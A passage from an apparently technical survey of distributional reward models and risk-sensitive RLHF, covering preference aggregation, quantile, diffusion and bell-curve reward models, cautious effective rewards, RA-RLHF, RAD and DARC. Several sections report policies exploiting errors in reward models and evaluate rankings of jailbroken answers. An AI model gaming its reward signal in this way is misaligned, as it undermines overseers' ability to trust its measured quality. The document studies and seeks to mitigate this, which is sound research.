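where y is an answer, π₀ is the starting model, and KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. This second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The best policy has a simple form: it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

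The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement. In a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, the reward model's scores kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. Quality, as measured by a stronger reward model that stood in for people, improved at first and then got worse, because the policy had learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model it was trained on.

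### What one score hides

A reward model may give two answers the same score because all the judges find them equally good, because half the judges strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, or because the model has learned too little to tell them apart. Mistaken labels can also make the two scores closer.

People often disagree about how good an answer is. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, analysed two datasets in which several people judged the same answers. In one, ratings of helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 differed by at least 2 points for 43% of answers. In the other, judges took opposite sides in 46% of comparisons. People agreed much more about harm, with 87% of judgements unanimous.

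Some of this disagreement is error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions judges who mistake length for helpfulness and judges whose standards drift over time. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement can also come from ambiguous questions and differing values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common statistical model that gives each judge a number for how closely their choices follow a shared reward. This works for careless judges, but it treats judges with different values as unreliable.

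### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although a minority of users need to know about it.

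They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit combines such judges by a voting rule, the *Borda count*, which ranks each answer by its average share of the vote against the others. An example adapted from their proof has three answers and three groups of judges:

| Answer | Score from 60% of judges | From 30% | From 10% | Mean score | Average vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
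| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

A has the highest mean and wins a majority against each of the others, but the reward model will rank B first because B beats C by 90% to 10%.

The proof is short. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero for every answer's score, which means that the answer's predicted vote shares against all the others add up to its actual ones:

Σ σ(r(A) − r(C)) = Σ P(A preferred to C), summed over every other answer C

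An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted share of votes against every rival, so the ranking by score must match the ranking by total votes. This assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give any answer any score.

No other method can always recover the mean from comparisons either. Suppose every judge scores one answer 0. If half the judges score a second answer 3 and the other half score it −1, its mean is 1. If the two halves instead score it 1 and −3, its mean is −1. The votes split evenly in both cases, so the comparison data are identical.

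### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict how scores vary with the hidden context. One version predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s for each answer. When people prefer A to B, its loss is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The other version puts probabilities on ten evenly spaced scores, much as C51 does with returns, and maximises the probability that a score drawn for A beats one drawn for B.

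The spread is meant to represent differences between judges or between their goals. Mistaken labels also widen it, because the loss cannot distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion. It does not include uncertainty due to limited data, so unlimited data would not shrink it to zero. The loss also draws the two answers' scores independently, although the same judge scores both. If half the judges give A and B scores of 3 and 2, and the other, stricter half give 1 and 0, everyone prefers A, but independent draws would favour A only 75% of the time. To fit the votes, the model has to predict less spread than the judges' scores have.

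The main test used a dataset in which people had judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not show which standard they had used. The researchers then took 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with one safe answer and one "jailbroken" answer, and counted how often the jailbroken one scored higher.

| Reward model | Judgements used | Jailbroken answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
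|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A jailbroken answer is helpful but harmful, so its predicted scores are widely spread and its low quantile is poor. Ranking answers by that quantile instead of a single score cut failures from 47 prompts to 25. Ranking by the distributional models' means increased failures, so the benefit came from ranking cautiously.

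The experiment favoured the method, though. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which goal the judges had used, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. They also tested only how the reward models ranked existing answers, without training a chatbot on the scores.

### Learning from ratings

A rating of a single answer carries information that a comparison lacks. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts opinions of an answer into six categories, from helpful and harmless (worth 1) to unhelpful and harmful (worth −3). Its reward model predicts the share of people who would choose each category. To compute the loss, probability is moved between categories until the predicted shares match the real ones. Each amount moved is multiplied by the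 difference in worth between the two categories, and the loss is the smallest possible total.

Suppose 90% of people find an answer helpful and 10% find it neutral, a category scored 0.5. If the model instead predicts "unhelpful but harmless" (scored −1) for the 10%, the loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it predicts the worst category for them, the loss is 0.35. Cross-entropy would treat the two mistakes alike. This loss is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which C51 could not minimise from single samples. It works here because each target is a whole distribution. However, "helpful but harmful" is also scored −1, so the loss does not penalise confusing it with "unhelpful but harmless".

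A commercial language model playing various characters supplied the training labels, so the spread in this model represents differences between simulated people. The policy was trained only on the mean. On unfamiliar prompts, real people choosing among the answers of five models picked this method's answer 29.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for Bradley–Terry. A version with cross-entropy got 17.8%, so predicting a distribution was not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

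Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, applied the quantile loss to ratings of 19 attributes, such as truthfulness and code style. For each attribute, a simple linear model predicts 19 quantiles, at levels from 0.05 to 0.95, from the features of a frozen language model. Another network reads the prompt and chooses weights g for combining the attributes:

combined quantile at τ = Σ gₘ × (quantile of attribute m at τ)

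Averaging quantiles is different from mixing distributions, although Dorka calls the result a mixture. If an answer is certain to get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, equal weights make every combined quantile 0.5. The spread is then zero, so the combined distribution does not show the conflict that distributional preference learning is designed to detect. In general, any spread in the combined distribution comes from variation in ratings within each attribute. That variation includes disagreement and noise, but also real differences between answers that the linear model cannot distinguish.

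On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the quantile model scored 91.2, while ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8. The quantile model scored slightly lower on safety (91.1 against 92.2).

Dorka also trained one language model on the mean score and another on a cautious score, the average of −exp(−λr), which penalises low rewards heavily. The second model's answers had higher low quantiles of reward and a similar mean. But Dorka used the same reward model to train the language models and to score their answers, so this experiment cannot show that people would have found fewer answers terrible.

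### Fixing the scale of the spread

Training a bell-curve model on comparisons also leaves its scale undetermined, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change the choices it predicts. But the scale can change which option a cautious rule picks. Suppose A has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and B has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The model predicts that people will choose B 81% of the time, and a cautious rule that subtracts half the variance from the mean also scores B higher, by 1.5 to 0.875. If all four numbers are multiplied by 4, the prediction is still 81%, but the cautious rule now scores A higher, by 2 to 0.

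*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two extra labels per answer solve this. One records whether the answer clears a low bar, and the other whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one, its reward must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

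The method improved both reward models and the language models trained with them on four datasets with divided opinions. But Fang and colleagues took the extra labels from other reward models or language models acting as judges, so the scale of the predicted disagreement depends partly on how much those models' scores vary rather than how much people disagree.

### Diffusion reward models

Wang and colleagues' *diffusion* model is the most flexible of these and assumes neither a bell curve nor a fixed list of quantiles. It learns by adding random noise to real ratings and predicting the noise. To score an answer, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, which produces one possible set of ratings. It repeats this 32 times and usually averages the results.

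The table compares it with ArmoRM, with a newer version of Dorka's quantile model, with a bell-curve model called URM, and with Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives a single score and was trained on much more data. The last column leaves out RMB, one of the six tests.

| Reward model | Prediction | Average, six tests | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | One number per attribute | 62.3 | 61.9 |
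| Quantile model | Quantiles | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| URM | Bell curve | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion model | Samples | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | One number | 76.9 | 76.0 |

The diffusion model's lead over the other two distributional models comes entirely from RMB. The single-score model is ten points ahead of all three, so good data seem to matter far more than the form of the prediction. Drawing more samples mostly averages away noise that the diffusion model itself introduces. Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage because it raised accuracy on one test from 56.5% with one sample to 65.6% with 32, but ArmoRM scored 66.5% on that test in a single pass.

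Their check against repeated human ratings is more valuable, because it tests whether the learned spread matches the spread in people's ratings. For helpfulness, rated from 0 to 4, the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for predicting the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the diffusion model was better by this measure but slightly worse by two others.

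The predictions had separate peaks for 63% of the answers that divided people into high and low raters, but also for 38% of the answers on which ratings differed by at most one point. The spread therefore contains real information about disagreement, along with many false alarms.

Using the spread for decisions helped only a little. Scoring each answer by its mean minus 0.4 standard deviations improved the choice among several answers by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Abstaining on the most uncertain 30% of cases raised accuracy on RMB by 5 to 7 points, but a single-score model can also abstain when two scores are close. In a full RLHF run, a language model trained on the diffusion model's scores got 74.8 on a conversation test, compared with 73.6 for the best single-score alternative.

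### Ensembles measure something else

None of these models is designed to measure the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. To estimate it, researchers usually train an *ensemble* of reward models and measure how much their predictions differ, as with the ensembles of critics described earlier. They use the average prediction as the score.

If judges split evenly over a familiar answer, every model in an ensemble may learn the same middling score, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty. A distributional model can show the split. For an unfamiliar kind of answer, the ensemble's models may give very different scores, while a single distributional model may still predict a narrow range.

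*RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles with Bayesian methods, which infer a range of plausible weights for one network. The underlying language model's size and starting weights mattered most. Most earlier work had started from general-purpose models, but models already tuned to score answers would have been better.

Researchers do not always distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) adjusted PPO for the variance of the reward, and the resulting language models had less variable rewards than those trained with ordinary PPO. In one setup, the variance came from an ensemble. In another, it came from the range of scores a language model gave each text when imitating a diverse population, so the same adjustment responded to disagreement within that population.

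### From a distribution to one effective reward

RLHF needs a single number for each answer, and the ordinary objective uses only the mean reward. It therefore scores an answer with a certain reward of 2 the same as one with an even chance of 0 or 4. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived two *effective rewards* that depend on the spread, each of which requires an extra assumption.

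The optimistic version starts from the best policy for a known reward, which multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, one can average this factor over the possible rewards. The effective reward r̃ is the sure reward that would give the same factor, so exp(r̃/β) = E[exp(r/β)] and

r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)]

The cautious version imagines an opponent who replaces the predicted distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays β × KL(Q, p) for the change. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

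r̃ = the minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p)

To solve this, let w = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution p(r) exp(−r/β)/w, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting these turns the total into

β × KL(Q, Q*) − β log w

The first term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This is Howard and Matheson's certain equivalent from 1972, with θ = 1/β. A sure 2 is worth 2 under both formulas. The even chance of 0 or 4 is worth:

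| β | Optimistic | Cautious | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.93 | 0.07 | −18 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.52 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 1.8 |

If β is 1 and the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, the optimistic policy chooses the gamble 79% of the time and the cautious policy chooses it 21% of the time. As β grows, both formulas approach the mean.

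The cautious formula includes three existing rules for ensembles as special cases. A very large β gives the average of the members' scores, and a β near 0 gives the lowest score. For a bell curve, the formula exactly equals the mean minus a penalty, which is the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions this shortcut can be badly wrong. It gives the −18 in the table, even though the worst possible reward is 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. By their calculation, even the variance estimate from a five-member ensemble is typically off by about 71%.

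Whether to be cautious or optimistic depends on what the spread represents, not on the mathematics. If it represents ignorance, caution makes sense, because the policy will otherwise learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. If it represents disagreement, the choice is about whose opinion should count more, because caution gives extra weight to the people who like an answer least and optimism to those who like it most. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the drift penalty and for caution, and say they do so only for simplicity. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown whether this default works better than a tuned value.

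### "Distributionally robust" is different

*Distributionally robust* methods guard against a change in the data. Suppose 80% of the judges in the training data prefer short answers. A distributional reward model tries to predict that split. A distributionally robust method prepares for users who split differently, and it may give each answer only one score. It considers every data distribution P within some distance ε of the training distribution P₀,

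all P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ε

and trains for the worst of them. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, did this with three different distances. Their method did better than earlier robust and ordinary ones when the mix of preferences changed after training.

The two ideas overlap in the cautious formula above, which applies a robust device, the opponent, to a predicted reward distribution. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead start from a reward model with one score per answer and consider nearby scores that might be the true ones. They argue that preparing for the lowest possible reward is too pessimistic, so their method minimises the worst *regret*, the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy for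 the same true scores.

Suppose two answers score 2 and 1, and the errors in those scores may total up to 2 points. A policy that maximises its worst-case reward chooses each answer half the time, regardless of which scored higher. A policy that minimises its worst-case regret chooses the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. In the main experiment, which used a separate reward model rather than people to judge the results, the regret method reached a peak reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case-reward method.

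## Training and steering language models to avoid rare bad answers

RLHF raises the average score of a language model's answers, and a rare harmful answer barely affects that average. Suppose 99 answers in 100 score 1 and the other scores −10. Replacing the harmful answer with an ordinary one would raise the average by 0.11. Raising the score of each of the other 99 by 0.2 would raise the average by almost 0.2, so training rewards that change more, even though those answers were already acceptable.

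Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a second model to score how harmful each answer is, and limits the mean score. As in the robot tasks, a limit on the mean still allows rare but severe failures.

Cautious methods focus on the bad end of the score distribution instead, but they don't all use the same distribution. Scores vary because users send different prompts, because the model samples different answers to the same prompt, and because judges disagree about the same answer. Suppose a model's answers always score 10 on one prompt and 0 on another, and the two prompts are equally common. If all the answers are pooled, the CVaR at 0.5, which is the average of the worst half, is 0. If CVaR is computed for each prompt separately, the values are 10 and 0, which average to 5. Pooling directs training towards hard prompts, while the separate calculation directs it towards the worst answers to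 each prompt.

### Training on the worst of each batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) describe a method called RA-RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. It pools a batch of prompts with the language model's answers, then runs an ordinary PPO update on only the lowest-scoring answers.

Training on the worst answers from the start could cause the "blindness to success" that Greenberg and colleagues found in their maze. RA-RLHF therefore starts from a model that has already learned to imitate positive or harmless text, and it gradually narrows each batch to the worst answers. In a test on film reviews, it used all 128 answers for the first 30 rounds, then dropped answers at a steady rate. It trained on only the worst 40%, its target, for about the last ten of 194 rounds.

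The main tests used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and Wikipedia comments and other web text without toxicity. The table gives average scores, where higher is better, for the most negative or toxic prompts.

| Model | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Trained to imitate good text | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
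| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

On the two toxicity tasks, RA-RLHF's lead over RLHF is several times the variation between training runs. The lead on film reviews is less certain, because scores varied widely across only three runs. The table also doesn't cover terrible answers to ordinary prompts, a kind of failure that matters in practice.

RA-RLHF did not lower the average score over all prompts. It scored 4.58 on web text, against 4.29 for RLHF, and 1.24 on film reviews with the larger GPT-J model, against 1.01 for RLHF, with one run each. RLHF optimizes the average directly, so once fully trained it should score at least as high as RA-RLHF on that measure. RA-RLHF may have changed the model more, by concentrating on the prompts with the most room for improvement. In line with this, narrowing the target from the worst 40% to the worst 20% raised the average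 film-review score from 1.57 to 1.76, and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 46.3 to 48.6.

The larger problem is that the same classifiers supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. In one published example, a review begins by calling a television film horrendous, cheap and boring. The RLHF model's continuation stays hostile and scores −2.84, while the RA-RLHF model's continuation abruptly praises the film as a good comedy with nice casting and scores 0.29. The classifier measures sentiment, so it doesn't penalize contradicting the first half of the review. Chaudhary and colleagues did not have people judge the answers.

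### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models but replaces the limit on the mean cost. Its method, RAD, instead compares the new model's whole cost distribution with the starting model's. Ideally, at every quantile level, the new model's cost would be no higher than the starting model's, a condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*.

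Dominance would control the whole family of spectral risk measures at once. Each of these mixtures of CVaRs is also a weighted average of quantiles,

risk = ∫₀¹ w(τ) C(τ) dτ

where C(τ) is the cost at level τ and the weight w(τ) is never negative and never falls as the cost rises. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the highest tenth gives the CVaR at 0.1. If C(τ) is no higher for the new model at any level, then multiplying by w(τ) and adding up cannot reverse the comparison. The new model is therefore at least as safe by every measure in the family.

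RAD does not enforce dominance itself, however. It requires that

gain = ∫₀¹ w(τ) max(C_old(τ) − C_new(τ), 0) dτ

reach a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments. This adds up the improvements but ignores any level at which costs rose. If *loss* is the matching total for those increases, then

risk of old model − risk of new model = gain − loss

so a gain of 10 guarantees an improvement of 10 only if the loss is zero. Suppose every answer from the old model costs 0, while 90% of the new model's answers cost −20 and the rest cost 80. With equal weights the gain is 18, so the new model passes, although its worst tenth has gone from 0 to 80. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the gain is 0 and the model fails. Chittepu and colleagues say that the loss typically approaches zero by the end of training, but the example suggests that the weights matter a good deal.

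To train the model, RAD samples two answers to each prompt and computes the quantiles of the pooled costs. Each answer earns a reward for helpfulness, plus a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed. The bonuses grow while the gain is below its target.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. In the table, the cost model used in training classified answers as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini then compared each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The reward model used in training scored helpfulness.

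| Version | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | Similar |
| RAD, single quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% | Lower |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | Lower |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% | Lower |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% | Similar |
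| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | Similar |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | Similar |

The starting model gave safe answers only 55% of the time, so Safe RLHF had already achieved most of the improvement. RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. Versions of RAD that emphasise high costs did better, but on HarmBench only the power version's lead is clearly larger than the variation across three runs, with the exponential version close behind. As one would expect, the CVaR version had a better tail than Safe RLHF but a worse average by the cost model's scores, and its answers were less helpful.

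HarmBench is a useful check because it uses a different judge and unfamiliar prompts. But it does not test the tail directly, since it measures how often one answer is less harmful than another, not how harmful the worst answers are.

### One model with an adjustable level

RA-RLHF needs a new training run for each risk level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* instead gives the language model the level α as an input, as is done with risk-conditioned navigation agents. The training objective for each prompt is the CVaR of the scores of the model's possible answers. A small extra network learns, for each prompt and level, the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

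The model keeps five sets of adjustments to some of its weights, and a small network computes from the risk level α how to mix them. This adds about 1% to the model's parameters and 8% to the training time. Stating the risk level in the prompt, without training, gave much worse results.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which is even smaller than GPT-2. Training covered levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the table shows the CVaR of a harmlessness score at levels in between. The fixed models used RA-RLHF.

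| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Fixed, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches four separately trained ones, but so does the single model trained at α = 0.1. That model scores within 0.06 of the adjustable model at every level, and results varied by about 0.2 between training runs. On this task, a designer could use the most cautious model all the time. An adjustable level is worth having only if caution has a drawback, such as less helpful answers, and these scores measure only harm. On film reviews at α = 0.8, the adjustable model had a larger lead over the model trained at 0.1 (0.90 against 0.79), but the runs varied too much for this to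 be convincing.

A separate language model, Gemma 4, also rated the answers for safety. It rated the separately trained models' answers as safer in 52% to 56% of comparisons on the harmlessness task, a slight advantage that agrees with the table. This makes it less likely that the results come only from quirks of the training cost model. The paper still warns that training against a learned score may produce superficial improvements, and recommends human evaluation.

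### Choosing among finished answers

A developer can also change how a language model produces an answer without changing the model itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost during generation. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several complete answers and then chooses among them, treating disagreement between judges as the risk.

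DARC scores each answer by Howard and Matheson's certain equivalent, using the answer's ratings as the possible outcomes. Suppose four judges give one answer 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another 7, 7, 6 and 6. The first has the higher mean, 7 against 6.5. But at θ = 1 their certain equivalents are about 2.4 and 6.4, so DARC picks the second. One variant caps the gap between the mean and the certain equivalent. Another picks the answer with the least disagreement among those whose certain equivalents are close to the best.

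In the main human test, one group of judges supplied the ratings used to choose answers, and a different group rated the chosen answers. Picking the answer with the highest mean rating gave an average of 7.56 overall and 6.73 on the worst tenth of prompts. The least-disagreement variant raised these to 8.08 and 7.62. Caution can improve the average here because a few ratings give only a rough estimate of an answer's quality. The answer with the highest estimate is often one that got generous judges by chance, which is more likely when judges disagree widely. The gain was 0.13 points for the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement and 1.04 for the fifth with the most.

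Most developers don't have several human ratings for every answer. DARC instead rewords each answer several times and measures how much a reward model's score changes. This measures the reward model's sensitivity to wording, which need not match disagreement between people. The rank correlation between the two was 0.65, or 0.41 after allowing for the answer's length and mean score. This method identified 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

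With this substitute, the least-disagreement variant lost a little average reward. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average fell from 4.53 to 4.46 on one set of prompts and from 4.52 to 4.38 on another. Sensitivity to wording fell by 19% and 25%, respectively, but these drops are less impressive than they look because the method selects for low sensitivity. DARC adds at most about 3% to the time per answer, but it can't help if every candidate is bad.

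### Rewarding the best of many attempts

In mathematics and programming, a checker can often test many attempts and keep one that works. A wrong answer then does little harm, so a designer may want a risk-seeking model that tries unusual solutions. Ordinary training tends to make a model concentrate on a few familiar solutions instead. This raises pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, but can reduce the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

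Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, modify GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Their objective for each problem is the optimistic effective reward described earlier, with 1/β in place of β:

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

A larger β now means more risk-seeking, and a negative β would make the same objective cautious. In training, the only change is to each answer's advantage, which becomes

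(1/β) × (exp(βr) / group average of exp(βr) − 1)

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and β = 2. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 2.14, compared with 0.94 under the ordinary rule. If only one is wrong, its penalty is 0.43 instead of 0.94. Training therefore shifts towards problems the model rarely solves.

Jiang and colleagues prove that ordinary updates can make the best answer less likely. For example, a model might give an excellent answer (reward 1) with probability 0.001, a decent one (0.6) with probability 0.6, and a useless one (0) otherwise. In their simplified setting, with one adjustable number per answer, an ordinary update boosts the decent answer so much that the excellent one becomes less likely. With β = 10, the excellent answer becomes more likely, but raising β further eventually slows learning. In tests on five language models and six sets of mathematics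 problems, they report that their method achieves better pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) than GRPO, with pass@1 as good or better.

Other methods optimise pass@k directly. According to *RSPO* (2025), a simple version of this gives undeserved credit to bad answers that are in the same group as a good one. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) addresses unstable training by making the advantages average zero, and covers graded rewards as well as right-or-wrong ones.

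Optimising pass@k can also lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the two goals never conflict on a single prompt. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which rises whenever p does. The trouble comes from training on many prompts together. The slope of this formula is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 8, that is 3.8 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time, but less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. If an update that helps with the hard prompt makes the easy one worse, pass@k training hardly counts the damage. Jiang and colleagues' objective keeps more weight on easy prompts, which may explain why it did not lower pass@1.

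A designer can also seek variety directly. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a method that aims to preserve different correct solutions. In tests on three models with up to 64 attempts per problem, its pass@k was consistently higher than that of GRPO and of pass@k training. Risk-seeking may therefore not be the most effective way to keep a model's solutions varied.

### Low scores and wrong scores

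Risk-seeking training is safest when a reliable checker supplies the reward. With a learned reward model, the highest-scoring answer in a group may have been scored wrongly, and a large β would reinforce that answer most strongly.

Caution about low scores does not solve this problem. When a reward model overrates an answer, the answer is unlikely to be among the worst in its batch, so RA-RLHF usually leaves it out of the update. This avoids reinforcing the mistake directly but doesn't correct it. Meanwhile, training pushes the low-scoring answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly, as the film-review example shows. To find out whether caution reduces exploitation, researchers would need to track an independent measure of quality as the training score rises, as Gao and colleagues did for ordinary RLHF.

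Chehade and colleagues tested a different kind of caution. They used two unchanged language models with 7 billion parameters each and chose between them at every token. One rule used only the reward-model score, while the other, TRAM, also penalised departures from a safe reference model. The first rule got the higher reward-model score, but GPT-4 preferred TRAM's answers overall, which suggests that the first rule was exploiting errors in the reward model. However, TRAM's penalty resembles the drift penalty in RLHF and does not use a distribution of scores.

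DARC addresses the problem more directly by combining three reward models and giving extra weight to the lowest of their scores. Compared with choosing the highest mean score, the least-disagreement variant did better on 296 prompts, worse on 36 and equally well on 168. But the same three reward models judged the results, so the test would not reveal a mistake they shared. The human test can't show whether DARC avoids exploiting reward models, because there it chose answers using human ratings instead. Rewording answers can also fail to reveal a reward model's bias if every version keeps the feature it overrates, such as length or an apologetic tone. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried rewrites that remove such features.
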